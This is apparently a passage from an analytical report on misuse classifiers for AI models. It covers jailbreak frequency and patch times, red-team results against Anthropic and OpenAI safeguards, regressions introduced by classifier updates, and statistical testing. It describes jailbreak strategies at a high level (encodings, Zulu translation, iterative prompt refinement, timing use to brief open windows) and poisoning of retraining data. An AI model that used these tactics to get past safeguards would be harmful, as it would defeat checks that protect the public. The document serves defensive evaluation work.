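The most serious weakness is that nobody knows λ. The developer can count only the jailbreaks it hears about. Anthropic had heard of no public universal jailbreak in about nine months, which by a standard rule of thumb implies a rate below one every three months, with 95% confidence. If each took five days to close, one would be open at most 5% of the time. But this estimate assumes that Anthropic would have noticed any public jailbreak, and it sets no limit on private ones. Anthropic could not say whether it found no jailbreaks in closed forums because none existed or because its contractors hadn't got in.

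A developer could estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by comparing separate searches. Suppose one red team finds six jailbreaks, another finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the jailbreaks. That puts the total at about ten, of which the two teams have found eight. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The developer's estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks and miss the difficult ones.

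Habli considered a similar worry about surprises that no monitoring would catch. He answered that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists somewhere but people find it too late or give it low priority. That is reasonable for aircraft, where nobody hides the warning signs, but someone who plans to misuse a jailbreak will hide it. Anthropic's better reply is that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a patch for a reported one may also block some that nobody reported.

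Jailbreaks also differ in how much help they yield, and a single figure for the share of time a system is exposed does not reflect this. Suppose twelve appear in a year. Two preserve nearly all of the model's ability, and the team closes them in three days on average. The other ten badly degrade its answers and stay open for 20 days. Some jailbreak is then open 43% of the time, but a strong one is open less than 2% of the time. Sorting repairs by severity is sensible, and Anthropic does it. But it is hard to decide quickly which jailbreaks are strong, since the company has done only limited testing to support its own view that most of them degrade the model.

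### Whether brief access is enough

The argument depends on the attacker needing continuous help. If repair times are exponentially distributed, as simple models usually assume, with an average of five days, about one jailbreak in 400 stays open for 30 days, so an attacker who needs a month of uninterrupted help would almost never get it from a single jailbreak.

The same figures look much worse if an attacker needs only one session. If jailbreaks appear once a month on average and each takes five days to close, the chance that at least one is open at some point during a 60-day project is about 89%. An attacker could prepare questions in advance, wait for a jailbreak, and ask them all that afternoon. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of requests per day. That is plausible for questions that arise from the previous day's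 failed experiment, but much less so for questions about the overall plan.

This danger depends mainly on how often jailbreaks appear. To reduce it, a developer has to make jailbreaks harder to find, and showing this requires evidence about the classifier itself.

### A safeguard that was switched off

Clymer and colleagues also rely on the claim that the safeguards stay in place. They support it with the developer's own rules and the observation that no outsider seems able and motivated to remove them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that happened without an outsider. The classifiers were missing from contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The figure of 133 million doesn't show how many chats concerned anything dangerous, and contractors are a smaller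 group than the public. But because no jailbreak was necessary, bounty hunters and forum watchers had no jailbreak to find.

Anthropic had described a suitable check in February. It regularly sends the same test prompts to its own service and to two cloud providers to verify that each blocks the same content. This check can reveal a missing classifier only on the routes it covers. Habli's slides quote the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod on the danger of "paper safety", which arises when the documented safety case no longer matches the real system. For a developer that relies on its response process, the easiest protection against this is to automatically test every route by which anyone, including its own staff and contractors, reaches the model.

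## Whether repeated patching makes a safeguard harder to break

A fast patch shortens T, the time a jailbreak stays open. It may also lower λ, the rate at which new jailbreaks appear, depending on how many weak points the classifier has. If the number is limited, each patch leaves fewer, and a developer with a long record of patches can reasonably claim that its classifier has become hard to break. If the weak points are practically endless, the same record shows only that the staff respond quickly.

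How much patching helps depends on how many weak points the safeguard has. Suppose all weak points are equally easy to find and a red team needs 30 hours on average to find the next one. If the safeguard has 20 weak points, closing ten doubles the time to 60 hours. If it has 1,000, closing ten adds about 18 minutes. In practice, some weak points are much easier to find than others, and people tend to find the easy ones first, so the first few patches should help more than later ones. If each patch also opens one new weak point on average, the time need not rise at all.

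### Penetrate and patch

Computer security specialists had this argument half a century ago. In 1972 and 1973, a US Air Force team tried to break into Multics, a multi-user operating system, to find out whether people with different security clearances could safely share one machine. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that Multics could not be certified as secure, although its design was significantly better than those of other systems of the time.

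They also summarised an earlier Air Force panel's objections to the usual way of securing such systems, in which a team of experts attacked a system and programmers fixed the flaws the experts found. This practice became known as "penetrate and patch". The panel considered insecurity a fundamental weakness that "patches" could not correct, and pointed out that attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but can't prove that none remain. Schell returned to military computer security in *Computer Security*, a 1979 article reprinted as Schell (2013). It opens with an invented KGB officer announcing that the Soviet Union has penetrated American computers.

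The panel instead proposed redesigning the system around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. The monitor had to meet three conditions: nobody could tamper with it, every attempt had to pass through it, and it had to be small enough for someone to prove it correct. A misuse classifier does a similar job, and a developer can work towards the first two conditions, though Anthropic failed to meet the second with its contractor conversations for eleven months. No developer can yet meet the third, because nobody can prove a neural network with millions of weights correct. One reason is that nobody can write an exact definition of a harmful answer for the proof to use.

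Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, rated Multics as more secure than the systems of 2002, despite the holes they had found in it. If they were right, decades of patching had not made other systems as secure as one with a good design. But they were comparing a system they had studied closely with a whole industry, and the rating is theirs alone.

The objection refutes any claim that a patched system has no holes left, but functional safety doesn't require that. Engineers accept that the tank's automatic shutdown will occasionally fail, because they can estimate how often. A developer could defend repeated patching in the same way if it could show that breaking the classifier takes more and more work.

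### Whether software vulnerabilities run out

Two studies tried to measure this for ordinary software. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used a US government database of published vulnerabilities to check whether people found fewer vulnerabilities in particular versions of programs, including Windows and Solaris, as each version aged. He found no clear evidence that they did. The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities was either not shrinking or shrinking too slowly for his data to show it.

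Rescorla argued that when a company announces a vulnerability and its patch, attackers learn about the vulnerability and can use it against customers who haven't installed the patch. This harm is justified if attackers would soon have found the vulnerability anyway. But if the software has a very large number of vulnerabilities, attackers probably weren't about to find the one a friendly researcher reported, so patching it protects few people.

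The first half of this applies weakly to misuse classifiers, because the developer runs the classifier on its own computers and can update it for everyone at once. The second half applies fully. A bounty hunter's report protects against a would-be weapon maker only if both would have found the same jailbreak, or the patch also blocks the one the weapon maker would find.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it, so they could separate code already present when the study began from code added later. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were in the older code, and people reported these at a falling rate over time. The decline was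 slow, because half of the vulnerabilities in the older code took at least 2.6 years to be found.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and OpenBSD may not be typical. But its result fits the model above. A fixed body of code has a limited number of holes, and people who keep fixing them will gradually run out.

The OpenBSD result depends on code staying fixed. In the last version studied, 61% of the lines had not changed since before the study began. Retraining changes the whole classifier, so no part of it stays the same through seven years of searching, or even seven weeks. Developers also replace the underlying model. In this respect a classifier is more like new code than old code, and the OpenBSD result gives little reason to expect its weak points to run out.

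Retraining a classifier on one jailbreak also blocks many variants of it, as Peng and colleagues found with their altered attacks, whereas a software patch usually closes only one hole. If jailbreaks fall into a modest number of families, patching could reduce the number of families that still work, even though attackers can write endless individual prompts. This is the best theoretical reason to think that patching converges, but only measurements of how hard real classifiers are to break can confirm it.

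### From ten minutes to seven hours

The strongest published sign of progress comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. For each of two models released six months apart, expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests connected with biological weapons. With the earlier model they needed ten minutes, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. With the later one they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack.

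The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But its attack on the later model got answers to 89% of the requests, compared with 98% for the first attack. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The 40-fold figure reflects several causes. The Institute credits new layers of protection, such as better safety training and live monitoring, and greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The comparison is also between a known weakness in the earlier model and an unknown one in the later model. An ordinary patch would have closed the known weakness and forced the red-teamers to look for a new one, which might have taken an hour or a week. Nobody reported trying this, so the share of the gain that patching could have produced is unknown. The Institute calls the models only A and B, so readers can't tell whether one company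 made both.

Other comparisons in the report suggest that the effort developers put in matters more than the passage of time:

- For one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request.
- Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold in how long they withstood attacks on the same subject.
- A model whose weights anyone can download fell in 20 minutes, while a well-defended closed model lasted five hours. Developers can't patch a downloaded model, but it also lacks the surrounding classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of patching.

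The Institute used data from a public attack competition to check whether newer models are harder to break because they are more capable. It found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and it attributes most of the rest to the resources developers had spent on defences.

### Four designs from Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar red-teaming exercises against four successive designs, which gives a longer series. They counted an attack as a serious breach when it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

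| Design | Serious breaches | Queries | Breaches per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | None |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | None |

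In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, the last design had one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find. This is about the best published evidence for a developer's claim that its safeguard is becoming harder to break.

The breach counts are still small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, the last design would have one or none of the 14 breaches about 15% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger when the three later designs are combined. Together they had eight breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in 20. The differences among the three are too small to interpret.

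The results also depend on who was attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer that reported only the bounty result would have overstated the cascade's strength, and a bounty result alone could overstate the final design's strength too. The bounty rules, the questions and the guarded model also changed between exercises.

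Each exercise tested a new design, so none of these gains came from patching alone. The team built the exchange classifier in response to jailbreaks that red-teamers had found, but it used a different design, as the Air Force panel would have recommended. The series is therefore evidence for redesign, but it does not show whether 30 patches to the first design would have done as well.

### Testing between fixes on GPT-5.6

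OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to a test of patching. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 with a set of classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The card describes several rounds in which the AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI improved them in response, and the Institute attacked again.

In every round up to publication, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse. Its testers often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Some allowed the model to work through long tasks such as developing attacks on software. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and added measures against each one before release. The Institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

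That expectation agrees with Karger and Schell, and is the most direct published judgement on whether these patches were using up the supply of flaws. The people who made it had just watched several rounds of patching. The Institute's testers could also see the exact wording of the policy, the screening model's reasoning, and its verdicts as they happened. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and would presumably need longer.

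OpenAI did not give the number of rounds or the hours that each jailbreak took, so the Institute's success in every round does not show whether patching made the safeguard harder to break. Patching would have been working if the testers needed two hours in the first round and 20 in the last, but only delaying the next jailbreak if they needed five hours in every round.

Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI says that many of the private red-teamers it hires build up knowledge and methods across launches. A safeguard could therefore become much stronger while the time needed to break it stays the same. This is a fair defence of patching, but real attackers learn too, and the public's protection depends on how long a current attacker needs to break the safeguard.

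OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 hours of processor time, shows the effect of a single repair. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% using the same jailbreak, and none after further measures. OpenAI notes that the last figure is for this attack. Because the attack had guided the repair, its failure afterwards is weak evidence about how other attacks would fare.

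### New training in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI attributes the rise to new training techniques that make the model itself more robust. The model's own robustness is a separate layer of protection from the classifiers.

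The wider results support that explanation. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists the share of jailbreaks in fixed test sets that each of several models resisted. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model in the same family as Astra.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
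| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

Resistance rose sharply in every subject within one generation of models. If OpenAI had closed one hole after another, one would expect uneven progress, with the largest gains where its staff had received the most reports. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cyber figure moved by only two points, well within the margin of error, and resistance to the high-risk biology jailbreaks fell. OpenAI had concentrated on the classifiers in that release, so the flat figure shows only that the model's own refusals hadn't benefited, not that the work was wasted.

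A model can score well on such a test by refusing almost everything. OpenAI thinks this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. It seems to explain little of Astra's gain, since Astra answered 97.8% of a set of harmless biology questions, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, an outside organisation, measured a smaller gain and a larger drop in harmless requests answered. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

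The test sets are also fixed, and a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming much harder to break in a new way. In OpenAI's other tests of Astra, staff reran old jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, and systematic variations of established attacks also failed. But when the staff searched for new methods, they found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and had to add further measures. They had the same kind of privileged view as the Institute's testers, which made the search easier.

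So the old holes and the variations OpenAI tried stayed closed, but new holes still turned up. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks that gained forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Equivalent tests of GPT-5.6 did produce findings that OpenAI had to address, but OpenAI judged them by different criteria, so the change from some findings to none is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. The card's account of safeguard testing includes no jailbreak test by the AI Security Institute, which had broken through in every round two months earlier.

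Patching and redesign are more connected than they appear in these comparisons. Developers can use jailbreaks collected during one release as training examples for the next, and engineers can use patterns in the reports to identify which part of the design to replace. Each patch may add little long-term robustness, but the patched jailbreaks together may add much more if the developer uses them to build a new safeguard.

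### Measuring the effect of patching alone

A developer could test whether patching itself makes a classifier harder to break by keeping one design and one underlying model, patching every jailbreak its red team finds, and recording the hours until the team finds the next one. The red team's access would have to stay the same throughout. Because the testers learn, the developer would also occasionally bring in a new team of similar skill and compare its time with the first team's time at the start.

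The series of jailbreaks would have to be fairly long to show whether patching helps. Suppose the first five jailbreaks take ten hours each on average and the next five take twenty. If search times vary as randomly as simple models assume, a doubling like this would appear about one time in seven even if the patches had no effect. Twenty or more jailbreaks on one design would give a much clearer answer, but a developer that replaces its classifier's design every few months may never collect that many.

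Much of the necessary information already exists. Bounty programmes record when people submit jailbreaks, and the Institute and OpenAI know how long each round took. Until someone publishes such a series, a developer can use its patching record as evidence about T, but to estimate λ it needs to know how many hours a fresh red team spends attacking its current classifier.

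## What a hurried update can break

A patch can block the jailbreak it was written for but also reopen an older one, make the classifier reject harmless questions, or crash the service that runs it. Most measurements of these failures come from related fields, because developers of misuse classifiers rarely publish what their updates made worse.

### New errors in a better model

Image recognition researchers met this problem some years before anyone patched a chatbot's classifier. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. It compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their answers differed on 10.4%. If gains and losses balance, replacing one network with the other would create new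 errors on about 5.2% of images without changing overall accuracy.

A much simpler model behaves in the same way. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained pairs of basic statistical models of credit risk on identical data. On average, the second version was right on only 94.5% of the cases that the first had got right. Most of the lost cases were close calls, but in some, one of the two versions had been very confident. A developer who retested only requests near a classifier's threshold would therefore miss some regressions.

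Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 old jailbreak prompts and runs both versions of a misuse classifier on them:

| | New version blocks | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocked | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version missed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The update has halved the share of attacks that get through, from 10% to 5%, but 20 attacks that the old version blocked now work again. If all 20 belong to one type of jailbreak with 50 prompts in the collection, of which the old version blocked 45, the new version blocks only about half of that type. Anyone who remembers that jailbreak can go back to using it.

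An update can raise a model's average accuracy while sharply lowering its accuracy on a few categories. Srivastava and colleagues retrained a system that reads printed characters on a larger set of examples, after deliberately mixing up some of the labels for easily confused characters. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital letter Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not changed its labels. A classifier patch carries a similar risk because language models write most of its training examples, and a batch with wrong labels on one subject could make the classifier less accurate on another.

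*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect for deliberate attacks. Image classifiers that resisted attacks better on average than their predecessors were still fooled by some attacks the predecessors had withstood. The researchers searched for a new attack on each version instead of reusing the old one, which is closer to what an attacker does. A jailbreak that no longer works word for word on a new classifier may work again after small changes, so a replay test needs variants as well as the original prompts.

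A developer can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one, more heavily on images that the old one had labelled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, and the overall error rate was almost the same (30.5% against 30.3%). Roughly a third of the flips remained, so the method makes testing easier but does not replace it.

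### Forgetting

Larger losses can occur when a developer continues training the deployed classifier only on new examples. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those examples. The same weights also produce the classifier's verdicts on older cases, and nothing in the training penalises changes to those verdicts. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier performance catastrophic forgetting.

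*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) measured how further training can weaken a chatbot's refusals. After a safety-trained Llama 2 model was trained further on school maths problems, 66.0% of attacks on it succeeded, even though the new data contained nothing harmful. Two methods that keep earlier examples and use them during the new training held the figure below 2% and lowered performance on the new task by less than two percentage points. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), however, finds that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve refusals. It attributes this to models learning to refuse very different requests with the same stock phrases, which are easy to learn and easy to lose. A classifier gives a verdict instead of a written refusal, so further training may weaken it more or less than either study suggests.

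Sangfor avoids this kind of forgetting because it trains a fresh model for each update on all the examples it has kept, so the next version inherits nothing from a failed one. Ming and colleagues also tested an update whose newest batch contained only examples that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. The updated guardrail blocked 8.8% of harmless questions about gambling, compared with 1.5% when the batch also included examples that the guardrail already handled well. These easier examples take extra computing, but they keep the correction from going too far.

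The score on one of Sangfor's general benchmarks fell from 77.75 to 73.76 after the gambling update, then recovered most of the loss in the next version. The company's release rule covers only the new threat and earlier threats, so this drop could not have stopped the release. Even if the rule had covered general benchmarks, the drop would have been within its five-point limit.

### How fast AdaptiveGuard learns and what it keeps

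In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a guard model adapts to jailbreaks and how much it forgets in the same experiment. Their guard is a small model with 137 million weights that screens prompts, flags any that look unlike its training data, and trains on the flagged ones. For each of ten published types of jailbreak, they fed the guard about 50 examples one at a time and tested it after every update on 50 others.

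AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, needed a median of 4 when updated the same way. One update of AdaptiveGuard took 0.6 seconds. Attacks that hid requests in an encoding or translated them into Zulu took longest to learn.

The researchers measured forgetting with 954 ordinary prompts, about two-thirds of them harmful. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on these changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates and ended at about 85%. The larger version of LlamaGuard scored 80%, but AdaptiveGuard had trained on the collection the test prompts came from, so its lead doesn't show that it forgets less.

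The AdaptiveGuard classifier can be updated by retraining all its weights or by using LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. In a comparison, both versions caught nearly every new attack, but the fully retrained one scored 80% on ordinary prompts and the LoRA one scored 85%. A developer in a hurry might therefore lose about five percentage points less on ordinary prompts by changing less of the classifier.

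The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether the guard still catches old jailbreaks after later updates. For the main results, Yang and colleagues restarted from the original guard before each new type of attack, so forgetting could not build up. They also updated one guard through all ten types in sequence, and it caught 100% of the test prompts for each. But they scored each type just after the guard had learned it and didn't retest the first type after the tenth. The test therefore can't establish their conclusion that the guard retains its knowledge of earlier attacks.

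The update examples were also all harmful. A guard that learned to block everything in Zulu would score 100% on the Zulu attack and do no worse on ordinary English prompts, but it would refuse every harmless question in Zulu.

### Harmless questions that a patch blocks

When Anthropic tested rapid response in May 2025, the update that stopped most of the later attacks also increased false positives. It raised the share of questions blocked in the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

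The patched classifier would block 36 more of every 1,000 graduate biology questions. GPQA has only a few hundred questions across three sciences, so the measured rise probably comes from a handful of them and the true figure could be quite different. The update also used variants of thousands of earlier attacks, and a patch for one jailbreak might cause a smaller rise. The block rate before the update may matter more than the rise, because the classifier was already blocking about one in six of these questions.

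This increase would be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary traffic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a question of this kind. A sample of 100,000 conversations would then include 100 such questions, and the patch would block about four more of them. If the classifier blocks 0.1% of ordinary traffic, it already blocks about 100 conversations in the sample, and that number varies by about ten from one sample to the next by chance. In a test of 5,000 harmless specialist questions, the same rise would take the number blocked from 895 to 1,075, which would be easy to see.

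Another experiment shows how many harmless requests a classifier can refuse when its developer trains it on attacks without enough harmless material. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety system that stores past attacks in a memory, and compares it with retrained guards. A version of LlamaGuard retrained on the same interactions let through only about 0.2% of attacks, but it wrongly refused an average of 14.4% of harmless requests (range 8.5% to 18.6%), three times as many as the memory system. No company could run a general chatbot behind a classifier that refuses one harmless request in seven, and testing it on even a small sample of ordinary traffic would reveal the problem within minutes.

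### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, also continually updates its defences against people trying to beat them. Its Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that monitors a customer's computer for signs of attack. On Windows, the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates, with very different checks:

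| | Sensor release | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it delivers | Program code and AI models | Data that tells existing code which behaviour to look for |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, then validation | An automated validator, plus a stress test when a new template appears |
| Rollout | Company staff, then early adopters, then everyone | No staged rollout |
| Customer's control | May stay one or two versions behind | Little |

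CrowdStrike's engineers write Rapid Response Content by filling in a template, a form whose fields describe the behaviour to look for. In February 2024 the company added a template for attacks that misuse a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

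Several layers of testing failed to catch the mismatch because every test used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The template passed its stress test in March, and the first four updates that used it, in March and April, caused no trouble.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more updates, one of which required a specific value in the last field. The validator was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it approved the update. Sensors then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million Windows systems were restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the update but didn't fix those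 already crashing. About 99% of sensors were online again ten days later.

The company based its confidence in the July update on the March stress test, the validator's checks and the earlier successful releases, none of which had involved a real value in the last field. A team that has shipped 50 classifier patches without incident may have equally weak reasons to trust its tests if all 50 patches were for jailbreaks written in English.

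The July update was a routine release to gather data about possible new attack techniques, not an emergency. It took the fast route because of the kind of file it was. Delaying it by a day to test it on a few thousand machines would probably have done customers very little harm. A classifier developer could reserve its fastest route for jailbreaks that people are already using, and send routine improvements through a slower one.

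Afterwards, CrowdStrike changed both the software and the way it released updates:

- The sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, and the tools that build the sensor check the number of fields.
- Tests put a real value in every field of every template, and each new update goes through testing of its own, even if its template has already passed.
- Updates go first to a small group of machines and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage in which staff look for crashes or a jump in false alarms.
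- Customers can choose where and when they receive Rapid Response Content.
- Two outside security firms review the sensor's code, and a separate independent review covers the whole process from development to release.

Most of this applies to a misuse classifier. The exception is customer control over when patches are installed, because a customer who can postpone a patch may be the person using the jailbreak. Recovery should be easier, since a developer can restore the old version without working on customers' computers.

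A developer can design the service to return an error when the classifier is down, which cuts off users for a while, or to answer without the classifier, which lets every forbidden question through. Anthropic's 2025 report says this second kind of outage is worse than a period in which universal jailbreaks are available. The developer should choose between these designs and test the choice before it starts releasing patches quickly.

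CrowdStrike treated its update as data rather than code, and training examples are also data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that attack reports can corrupt the retraining pipeline that learns from them. Ming and colleagues begin every update with a person's confirmation, partly to guard against this, even though it takes staff time.

### Which quick checks catch which failure

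Even when a jailbreak is already in use, developers have time to replay old attacks against the patch, test it on harmless requests, release it in stages, and keep the previous version ready. Yang and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per prompt for the larger LlamaGuard. At that speed, one machine would take about three hours to test 10,000 old attacks, an hour and a half for 5,000 specialist questions, and 31 hours for 100,000 ordinary conversations. Twenty machines would finish all of these tests in under two hours, which fits the one to two hours that Anthropic reported for evaluating a new classifier.

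| Check | Failure it would have caught | Failure it would have missed | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old attacks and variants | An old jailbreak that works again, including one that the classifier has forgotten | Extra blocking of harmless questions | About 10 minutes on 20 machines |
| Sample of ordinary traffic | *Membrane*'s 14.4% of harmless requests refused | Anthropic's rise on biology questions | About 90 minutes on 20 machines |
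| Harmless specialist questions | Anthropic's rise on biology questions | Blocking in subjects or languages that the set leaves out | About 5 minutes on 20 machines |
| Staged release | The CrowdStrike crash, or a large jump in refusals | An old jailbreak that works again | Two hours or more for the first stage |
| Rollback | None, but it shortens any failure that staff notice | Any failure that nobody notices | Minutes, if staff have rehearsed it |

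These times don't include building the test collections. Specialists may need days to write several thousand good questions, but they can do it before any jailbreak appears.

The replay test works much better if the developer compares the two versions prompt by prompt. Anthropic ran one on stored attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early system. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the new one blocked 98.3%. The averages don't show how many of the 1.7% that the new system missed had been blocked by the red-teamed system. A list of those prompts would take almost no extra time to produce, and it could also reveal a weakness in a group that nobody had thought to score separately, such as requests in one language.

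Staged release would have helped CrowdStrike most. If 1% of the affected machines had received the update first, and staff had noticed the crashes before releasing it more widely, about 80,000 machines would have failed instead of more than eight million. A single test machine would also have crashed if it had loaded the actual update.

Running the automated tests and then a two-hour first stage delays full release by about four hours, which is short compared with the one to ten days that Anthropic allows for adjusting a classifier. Counting only exposure time, the two hours of tests are worthwhile if more than about 4% of untested patches would reopen a hole.

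None of these studies measured that share for a deployed misuse classifier. A developer can measure it by logging the lost prompts after each update. But even if no patch reopened anything, showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 4% would take about 75 updates. Sangfor met 15 new threats in about two months, and at that pace 75 updates would take about ten months.

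## How much test evidence carries over to a new version

The figure of 75 updates comes from a rule that testers use when a test produces no failures. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. The limit is 4% after 75 trials without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

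The true rate may be far below the limit. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against the opposite mistake of concluding from a clean trial that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to classifier tests, because another AI model often judges whether an answer was harmful. If that model overlooks half of the harmful answers, 300 clean attempts support a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

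### Trials from a fixed distribution

The rule also requires every trial to come from the same mixture of cases that the system will meet in use. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test that came close to this. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor and could fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The power company's simulator generated demands in realistic proportions. The company's engineers defined types of event, such as a pipe break, and varied details such as its size and location. If the software handled 4,603 of these demands without a failure, the company could be 99% confident that the software met the target.

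Some engineers doubt that statistical testing works even for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Standards bodies also disagree. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, and one of its annexes gives 300 failure-free demands as the amount needed for 95% confidence at SIL 1, and 300,000 at SIL 4. The aviation standard DO-178C offers no guidance on software reliability models, because its writers did not trust the results. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, favour statistical testing but call the information in the IEC annex "sparse and sometimes misleading".

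Attackers deliberately violate the assumption. Suppose that one in a million of the prompts in a test mixture would get past a classifier. Ten thousand random prompts would probably all fail, and the tester would correctly report an upper limit of 0.03% on the share that get through. But attackers don't choose prompts at random. They alter a failed prompt and keep the changes that bring them closer to getting past the classifier, so the limit is a poor guide to their success rate.

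Testers can recover some of the statistics by counting people instead of prompts, because red-teamers adapt as attackers do. If 300 red-teamers each spend 40 hours on a classifier and none finds a universal jailbreak, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar people would succeed in 40 hours. The red-teamers have to work separately, since 300 people who share notes provide far fewer than 300 independent trials. The 1% limit applies to real attackers only while they have the same skills and methods as the red-teamers.

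### Restarting the count

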